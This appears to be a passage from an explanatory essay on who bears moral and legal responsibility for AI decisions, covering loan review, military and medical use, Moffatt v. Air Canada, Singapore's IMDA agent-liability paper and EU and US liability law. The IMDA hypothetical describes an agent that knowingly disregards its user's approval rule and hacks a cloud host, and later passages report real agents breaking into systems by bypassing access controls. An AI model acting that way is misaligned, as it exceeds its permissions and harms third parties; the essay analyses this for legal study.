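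Article 22 also applies when the manager leads from behind and the system decides 210 of the day's applications alone. About 90 of those decisions would be refusals, which are solely automated on any reading of the article, so the bank needs an exception and a way for applicants to contest them. If one in ten refused applicants contested the decision, the bank would have nine more files to review each day. At sixteen minutes each, that is nearly two and a half hours of work.

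If authorities took every click on "confirm" as proof of human review, an organisation that honestly divided the work between people and an AI system could face more legal duties than one that pretended its staff reviewed everything. The law gives a sensible incentive only if authorities look at what the reviewer can actually do.

The wording of Article 22 may yet change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed restructuring it as part of amendments to the GDPR, in a bill separate from the changes to the AI Act. In March, EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reported in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that a compromise draft in the Council, where national governments negotiate, appeared to have dropped the restructuring.

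### Ceding control without ceding responsibility

UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which its member states adopted in 2021, is not binding but has a wider reach than EU law. It accepts that people will sometimes rely on AI because it works better, and allows them to cede control in limited contexts, as long as the decision to do so remains theirs. Under the Recommendation, an AI system can never replace ultimate human responsibility, and governments should ensure that ethical and legal responsibility can always be attributed to people or existing legal entities. As a rule, people should not cede life-and-death decisions to AI systems.

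This principle is close to leading from behind. It clearly rules out making the loan system an electronic person, but it helps much less in deciding which humans are responsible. The bank is a legal entity, so it could satisfy the principle by taking responsibility itself or, at least on paper, by naming the reviewer. But the Recommendation cannot make either of them meet the control and knowledge conditions, just as an officer cannot make herself blameworthy by signing a blank cheque. The principle works better as a test to apply before handing over a decision, which should happen only if someone has enough time, information and authority to answer for how the system makes it.

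Military policy departs from UNESCO's position on life and death. The AI Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes. The main US policy, the 2023 version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each attack. Simpson, in *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI‑Supported Military Decision‑Making*, quotes the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Such a weapon can comply with the policy if people exercised their judgement earlier, when designing it, testing it and choosing where to use it.

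That may give the responsible person more time than a last-second veto would, because she can think before the weapon is active. But she may not have enough information, since a place that contained only soldiers when she activated the weapon may contain civilians an hour later. The word "appropriate" lets officials demand tighter control in a city than at sea, but it sets no minimum. Unlike Article 26, the directive places a duty on individuals. Those who authorise, direct or operate these weapons must take appropriate care and follow the law of war, in addition to any command responsibility they bear.

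Keeping a person in the loop would not remove the difficulty. Simpson considers a commander whose AI system recommends plans that she can accept, change or reject. He compares this to the second game of Go between DeepMind's program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo's 37th move looked like a mistake to expert commentators, and the program had estimated the chance of a human playing it at one in 10,000. Later commentators thought the move had won the game. Simpson calls this "unpredictable brilliance", and expects armies to gain much of their advantage from AI in cases like this.

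Suppose the system recommends a plan whose risks are obvious but whose benefits the commander cannot see. If she rejects it and follows accepted military practice, she can defend her decision, but she may give up a decisive advantage. If she accepts it and it fails, she is accountable for a plan whose point she never understood. She has full authority to decide but cannot tell whether the plan is brilliant or mistaken. Simpson argues that even with a human in the loop, responsibility may have to be spread among several people and gaps in blameworthiness can arise.

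A track record would help her, as it sometimes does in lending. AlphaGo Zero, a later version, learned from 4.9 million games against itself, and anyone can count its wins. Armies can run simulations, but nobody can replay a war to see whether the strange plan was the right one. So the more lives a surprising plan puts at risk, the stronger the evidence she should probably demand for it. If her superiors order her to trust the system anyway, they take on much of the responsibility for the result.

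### The doctor who signs

Doctors had demanding rules about responsibility long before AI. In its professional code, the UK's General Medical Council expects them to work within their competence and to speak up when poor equipment or systems put patients at risk. A doctor who signs a treatment order answers for it to her regulator as well as her employer. The simplest way to apply these rules to AI is to treat it as another instrument and leave the doctor's responsibility unchanged.

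Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 empirical studies published between 2015 and October 2025. Only 27 raised accountability. The most common conclusion, reached by 13 of them, was that the clinician remains responsible. Two pointed out that influence over decisions was spreading to vendors, developers, implementers and the people who design the workflow. Strong and colleagues call this a mismatch between responsibility and control.

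Two papers are weak evidence of a trend, but an example shows how the mismatch could arise. Suppose a hospital's software marks a scan as urgent if it puts the chance of a brain bleed above 5 per cent, and the vendor raises the threshold to 10 per cent. A radiologist who reads the urgent scans first will now reach some bleeds hours later. The vendor has changed which patients wait, though her duties are the same and she has made no new decision. She can be responsible for reading each scan properly, but it would be unfair to hold her responsible for the order in which scans reach her unless she knew about the change and could have objected.

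The doctor may also have less time than the hospital thinks. Strong and colleagues describe "hidden work" that efficiency measures can miss. Clinicians check the system's outputs, deal with false alarms, resolve disagreements with it, record their reasons and explain the software to patients. If managers book more patients because the AI reads a scan in seconds, clinicians have to take the time for checking from other work.

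The most commonly proposed remedy was explanations, in 24 of the 140 studies, followed by training in 14 and ways to contest or override the system in 11. Only six studies proposed frameworks that specify roles and how to escalate a problem, and six proposed recording when and how AI influenced a decision. These priorities seem wrong. An explanation may help a doctor judge one recommendation, but the hospital still needs to know who should act when the vendor changes a threshold. Strong and colleagues also found that studies rarely test accountability, so there is little evidence that any of these measures works.

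British health workers seem to feel the mismatch. Nouis, Uren and Jariwala (2025), in *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making*, interviewed 28 clinicians and 12 developers and administrators at one National Health Service trust in the West Midlands. Of all 40, 28 thought clinicians should bear primary responsibility for what happens to patients, and 23 thought accountability should be partly shared with developers or the institution. At least 11 people therefore held both views, which are compatible if "primary" does not mean "sole".

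One doctor worried that "I'm the one signing the treatment orders" and wondered how much of the blame for bad advice would fall on the developers. Another expected patients to blame the doctor if the software recommended an invasive test that proved unnecessary. A developer asked whether giving a patient the wrong priority would count as the user's error or the algorithm's, and wanted an agreed procedure for reporting such cases. Half the participants warned against relying too much on the AI, and half wanted staff to review its recommendations before acting on them.

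Nouis and colleagues did not separate the answers by job, so the figures do not show what clinicians alone believed. Eighteen of the 58 people they invited did not take part, and the study included no patients. Junior staff in the discussion groups may also have hesitated to contradict their seniors. The interviews are better evidence of the problems staff run into than of how common each opinion is.

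Some of those problems concern information. An AI system for examining blood samples flagged red cells as abnormal without giving a reason, so staff had to investigate by hand. Another scientist found that a system was missing some abnormalities in patients from minority groups, and colleagues began to double-check everything. They had the authority to do so and evidently made the time. The staff who first relied on the system had not been warned and apparently had no reason to suspect a problem.

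Administrators at the trust said they log every AI recommendation and whether staff follow or override it. When errors recur, they investigate both the algorithm and the people using it. But clinicians worried that the AI's logs were not part of the trust's procedure for investigating serious incidents, so an investigator might have a doctor's signature but no record of what was on her screen when she signed.

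## Who is liable after harm

If a case reaches court, the judge has to decide who, if anyone, must pay. The van buyer would probably sue the bank, because the reviewer may have little money and the loan system, which is not a legal person, cannot be sued. A claim against a company can rest on the company's own fault, an employee's wrongful act or a defective product, and none of these requires proof that a particular employee deserves blame.

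In a negligence claim, the applicant argues that the bank itself was at fault. The court compares what the bank did with what a reasonable bank would have done. It can find that two minutes per file was too little time without deciding whose idea that was or whether that person meant well.

Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if it chose and trained them carefully. The claim requires a wrong by an employee, but an employee can be legally negligent without deserving blame. A beginner who does her best and still falls below the standard of a competent reviewer is negligent. If no competent reviewer could have caught the error in the two minutes the bank allowed, she was not negligent and the vicarious claim fails. But the negligence claim against the bank itself is then stronger, because the bank set the time limit.

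Under product liability law, a producer must pay for harm caused by a defect in its product, even if it took every reasonable precaution. The injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage.

An employer can sometimes avoid vicarious liability by showing that the employee was acting for their own purposes, not the employer's. That defence is not available when software causes the harm. The law firm Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) explains that the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it.

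The van buyer may still not get her deposit back. Common-law courts are reluctant to order compensation for carelessness that causes only financial loss, and a bank is generally free to refuse a loan. If the refusal was discriminatory, she would have a better claim, perhaps even against the developer. Dickinson Wright notes that in *Mobley v. Workday*, a US federal court let a job applicant argue that a company selling AI hiring software could be liable for discrimination as the employer's agent. Without discrimination, the van buyer may have no claim at all, even if the manager is plainly to blame.

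### A chatbot's false promise

She would also have a stronger claim if the bank had told her something false, for example if its chatbot had said that her loan was approved and she had paid the deposit because of that. Jake Moffatt was in a similar position in November 2022. After a grandmother's death in Ontario, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that people who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. This was false, as a page linked in the reply made clear. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights and applied in time, but Air Canada refused the discount.

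In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, recorded the airline's argument that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The airline did not explain why. The tribunal said the argument in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?* attributes the phrase "separate legal entity" to the airline, but the tribunal used it to describe what the argument implied.

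The tribunal replied that a chatbot is "still just a part of Air Canada’s website", and that the airline is responsible for everything on the site. It found that Air Canada owed Moffatt, as a customer, a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer, since customers have no reason to check one part of a website against another. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

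The tribunal found Air Canada careless without requiring anyone to identify the employee who set up the chatbot or explain how the mistake happened. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. The finding seems to rest mainly on the wrong answer and the airline's failure to explain it, so the ruling comes close to making a company guarantee what its chatbot tells customers.

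The ruling has little formal authority because, as Business Law Today points out, it is not a court decision and courts need not follow it. The tribunal decided the case on written evidence, Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline. Air Canada also claimed that its contract terms protected it but never produced them, so the tribunal did not have to decide whether a well-drafted disclaimer would have worked. The tribunal's answer to the separate-entity argument is still convincing, because an airline that chooses to offer customers a chatbot can check what the chatbot tells them.

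### An agent that broke into a server

Moffatt's case involved one company, one customer and one false statement, but an AI agent can use software from several companies and harm strangers. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents*, a discussion paper that Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published in May 2026, examines who would be liable in a hypothetical case of this kind.

Company Y supplies an AI personal assistant that can operate a web browser. A customer, Alice, lets it read an online document containing her card details and tells it to ask her before doing anything sensitive or high-impact, unless she has explicitly told it otherwise. One day she asks it to sign her up for a popular class when registration opens at midnight. At midnight the document is unavailable because Z, the cloud company that hosts it, is doing maintenance. The assistant's written reasoning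 shows it recognized that hacking Z would normally need Alice's approval. But she is asleep and the class might soon be full, so it breaks in. It disrupts Z's service and accidentally makes other customers' documents public, and some of those customers lose money to identity thieves.

| Party | What it controlled | What might make it negligent |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training, safety tests and general safeguards | Failing to train the model to follow instructions and avoid illegal acts |
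| Tool provider | The software that clicks and types in the browser | Failing to block a website known to be harmful, if the agent used one |
| Company Y | The agent's design and its features for human approval | Failing to test whether the agent obeys its users |
| Alice | Her instructions and the agent's access to her data | Setting no limits, although she did set some |
| Z | Its own security | Weak security, although Z met industry standards |

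Z's first difficulty is showing that Company Y owed it a duty of care. Singapore's courts require a sufficiently close relationship between the parties, and Company Y has never dealt with Z. A duty to everyone Company Y's agent might reach would be a duty to the whole world. Still, drivers owe a duty to strangers on the road, and a company that sends agents onto the open internet can expect them to interact with other people's systems. The comparison is imperfect because courts more readily impose duties to prevent injury than financial loss.

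Artzt and deVadoss argue in *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans* that legal duties should follow from an organisation's decision to let an agent act without prior human review. The organisation would not meet those duties just because a person could theoretically have intervened. Alice was asleep, so asking for her approval was a safeguard only if the agent would wait for her to wake up.

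Philosophers disagree about how specifically someone must foresee a harm, but negligence law has a fairly settled answer. The defendant must have been able to foresee the type of harm, though not the exact way it came about. IMDA gives the example of a company whose trading agent steals from other people's accounts. The company may not have foreseen theft, but it could have foreseen that the agent might cause financial losses, for example through bad trades.

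Whether this rule helps Z depends on how broadly the court describes the harm. "Financial loss" is easy to foresee from an agent that makes bookings with a credit card, but "loss from a cyberattack" is harder. Some members of the working group behind the paper thought that everyone who builds or uses agents has accepted the risk of surprises, because agents are known to behave unexpectedly. Smith and colleagues make a similar argument about foreseeably unforeseeable mistakes. Others in the group wanted a defined type of harm. The cyberattack was much easier to foresee by October than it had been in May, because OpenAI had acknowledged that its own agents had broken into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A company that now sells an agent with open access to the internet will struggle to argue that hacking by the agent was unforeseeable.

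Then Z must prove causation. The hack may have resulted from the model's training, Company Y's design, Alice's instructions or some combination of these. The agent's written reasoning shows that it noticed Alice's rule and disregarded it, which suggests that clearer instructions would have made no difference. But such reasoning does not always accurately describe what caused an action. Better evidence may be in training data and code that Z can obtain only through expensive litigation, if at all.

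Some claims also depend on what the defendant knew. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault at a Singapore cryptocurrency exchange led a trader's algorithm to sell at about 250 times the market rate. The exchange argued that the trades could be reversed because the other side had known about the mistake. A majority of the court looked at what the algorithm's programmer had known when writing it, found no such knowledge and upheld the trades. One judge would instead have asked whether any reasonable trader would have seen an obvious error. The majority's test suits a program that follows fixed rules but works badly for an agent that makes choices its programmer never considered, because the company running the agent could nearly always say that the programmer hadn't known about them.

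### Paying without proof of fault

Everyone in the class-booking case may have taken reasonable care. A negligence claim would then fail, and Z and the victims of identity theft would bear the loss, though they had the least say in how the agent worked. IMDA reports that most of the working group thought existing law could deal with many cases involving agents, but that claimants would often struggle to prove their claims.

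The group was divided over strict liability, which does not require fault. One version would make a single company, such as Company Y, pay the victims first and then recover part of the money from the others, so the victims would not need to find out whose mistake it was. If the model developer had gone bankrupt, Company Y would bear the developer's share rather than the victims.

Some members objected that strict liability treats a company that tests its agents the same as one that does not. The Business Times goes further and claims that strict liability removes the incentive to test, but the incentive remains if testing prevents harm. Suppose an untested agent would harm strangers 20 times a year and a tested one five times, at £10,000 each time. Under strict liability, the company would owe £200,000 a year without testing and £50,000 with it, so testing would save it money if the tests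 cost less than £150,000 a year. The stronger objection is that one agent could do enormous damage, and companies that cannot estimate what they might owe may stay out of the market. The group discussed capping the amount or limiting strict liability to high-risk uses. Four of its 27 members worked for Google, Meta or OpenAI, which have an interest in the outcome, though according to the group's paper, its views are not those of the members' employers.

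The European Union already has strict liability for defective products and is extending it to software. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces rules from 1985, under which lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product. Under the new directive, software is a product whether the customer downloads it or uses it online, but information alone is not. A company that develops an AI system counts as its manufacturer.

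The directive largely removes the excuse that Matthias thought a machine's ability to learn gave its maker. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning when deciding whether it is defective, and according to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. As heise online's *Software providers beware* explains, a manufacturer can also be liable for defects that appear after the sale, as long as it can still supply updates. If the manufacturer is based outside the EU, the injured person can claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative.

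The directive also makes cases easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose evidence. It can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or the causal link is likely.

According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the new rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, so they would not cover a loan system that the bank bought in 2025.

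Even if the system were newer, the directive would not help the van buyer much. People can claim compensation under it for death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not for purely financial loss, breaches of privacy or discrimination on their own. Her lost deposit is a purely financial loss. The class-booking case also falls outside the directive, because Z is a company and the victims of identity theft lost only money. If the agent had deleted their family photographs, the victims could have claimed the cost of restoring them.

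A second EU law, the AI Liability Directive, might have helped people with these other losses. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 for claims based on fault. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, it would have let courts request evidence from AI providers and, under certain conditions, presume causation. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it was likely to withdraw the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement" among member states. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) notes that the announcement followed a speech in Paris by the American vice-president, JD Vance, criticising the EU's approach to AI, but adds that the proposal's prospects were already poor. The Commission's *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025) made the decision official in October. A person who suffers only financial loss must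 therefore prove fault under national law, without the help the proposal offered.

In the United States, courts are still deciding whether AI systems are products. A Florida mother sued Character Technologies and Google in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, who had talked to an AI companion for months, died by suicide. According to Observer, the judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about what the companion said. The parties settled in January 2026 before any appeal, so the case set no precedent. *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from the Office of Senator Josh Hawley, describes a bill that would class AI systems as products nationwide.

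### Blaming the AI in court

California has banned the argument that the tribunal thought Air Canada was making. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, enacted as AB 316, anyone sued for harm who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue in their defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Baker Botts.

The ban was mostly a precaution. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) found no defendant who had won with this defence and cited Air Canada as one that had tried it. TechNet, a technology industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill because courts might read it as excluding all evidence about how an AI system had behaved. The final text allows evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault.

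These exceptions leave the ban rather narrow. If the class-booking case came before a Californian court, Company Y could not defend itself by saying that the agent acted on its own. It could still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do, and the agent's autonomy would be its best evidence. AB 316 therefore prevents companies from blaming the machine, but it does not ensure that a person or company will be liable. It also does not impose liability without fault, so a company that took proper care can still defend itself against a negligence claim.

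Two US senators want to go further for one type of harm. On 1 October 2026 Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which concerns hacking. The main federal law against hacking generally requires intention, which is hard to prove against a company that did not know what its agent was doing. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* explains how the bill would change this for two groups:

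- Operators would be liable if they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused damage or loss by hacking.
- Developers would face criminal and civil liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and did not put reasonable safeguards in place.

The rule for developers is clearer. A company that has tested its agent's hacking skills can hardly deny knowing about them, so the dispute would be over whether its safeguards were reasonable. The phrase "had reason to know" matters because a company that avoided testing should not escape liability. The rule for operators, as MeriTalk describes it, seems to attach recklessness to the agent. Recklessness normally means that someone knew of a risk and took it anyway, and it is unclear how a court would apply this to software. In MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, Hawley instead speaks of users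 who deploy agents "in a reckless way", which courts could apply much more easily.

Murphy said the bill would make the heads of AI companies develop AI responsibly or face prison. Unlike a civil claim against a company, a prison sentence requires proof of an individual's guilt. A prosecutor would have to show what a particular executive knew and failed to do, and in a large company many people may each have known only some of the relevant facts.

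The senators have introduced the bill (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). It is not law, and Dickinson Wright still describes it as a proposal. It may not pass, because Hawley's support for new AI regulation puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

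### Contracts that pass the loss on

Legislators are trying to make developers liable, but developers can use contracts to shift the cost to others. Under Company Y's terms in the Singapore case, users remain responsible for the agent's actions, which may be unexpected. Dickinson Wright quotes similar terms for business customers: the updated commercial terms of one of the biggest AI developers make the customer "solely responsible" if the AI makes a mistake.

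A contract normally binds only the parties to it. Z and the victims of identity theft never accepted Company Y's terms, so the terms alone do not stop them from suing Company Y. A disclaimer may still affect whether a court finds that Company Y had taken on a duty of care.

According to Observer, a supplier's promise to reimburse a company does not prevent the company's customers from suing it, and the promise almost certainly has a cap. Suppose the bank's contract makes the developer reimburse it for up to £200,000 of claims about the loan system. If the people the bank wrongly refused in a year win £750,000 in total, they can claim all of it from the bank, which can recover £200,000 from the developer and must pay the other £550,000 itself.

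Passing on a loss can be fair if the contract leaves each company with the losses it could have prevented. The developer should not have to pay for the bank's decision about how long its reviewer would have, and the bank should not have to pay for mistakes hidden in training data it cannot inspect. Whether the bank gets such a contract depends on its bargaining power. Alice has almost none, because she can only click "accept". The Singapore group worried that users would end up with all the responsibility if every company in the chain disclaimed it.

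Some laws limit these terms. Singapore restricts unfair disclaimers, and the new EU directive prevents manufacturers from using a contract to exclude liability to an injured person. A contract cannot change who deserves blame. If the developer knew that its system underrated people with short credit histories and concealed this with a general warning that AI makes mistakes, the developer would be to blame even if the bank had agreed to bear the cost.

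### Admitting, answering and owing

In 2026, AI agents targeted an Australian government website containing health information. Dickinson Wright lists this with other intrusions that year, including one at Hugging Face. OpenAI says it has notified "dozens of third parties" about its agents' actions, which included using exposed login details to bypass access controls.

Suppose a company whose agents entered such a website tells the people who run it, "We should have warned you sooner." It has admitted that it responded poorly, but it may still think the intrusion was nobody's fault. Air Canada made a similarly limited admission and still refused to pay. A year before the tribunal's ruling, an employee conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot.

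If the company says, "Our agents did this, and we owe you an explanation," it accepts moral responsibility, at least in the sense of being answerable. In Kiener's view, the people who built and ran the agents would owe that explanation even if they had taken every precaution. If they had ignored warnings that their agents were breaking into other systems, they would also be to blame.

The company's legal liability depends on which country's law applies and what the claimant can prove, so neither statement settles it. A late warning would usually make the company liable only for the harm that an earlier one would have prevented. For example, if the intrusion cost the agency that runs the website A$100,000, and a prompt warning would have saved A$30,000 of that, the admission would support a claim for A$30,000. To recover the rest, the agency would have to show that the company was liable for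 the intrusion itself.

OpenAI's defence in an American lawsuit also mixes these questions. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a non-profit, has sued the company under California's computer-access and unfair-competition laws. According to Dickinson Wright, OpenAI has replied that it published a technical report, slowed development and held back a model that did not meet its safety standards. These steps may reflect well on its response, but they have much less bearing on whether its agents' earlier actions broke the law. Florida's attorney general has sued both OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. To hold Altman personally liable, the attorney general would presumably need to show what Altman himself did wrong.

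Companies may avoid apologising for fear that a court will treat an apology as a confession. Some legislatures have tried to remove this fear. Under the Compensation Act 2006, which applies in England and Wales, an apology is not by itself an admission of negligence. The bank's manager could therefore apologise to the van buyer, explain the 20 per cent line and reopen her application without conceding that the bank owes her the deposit.
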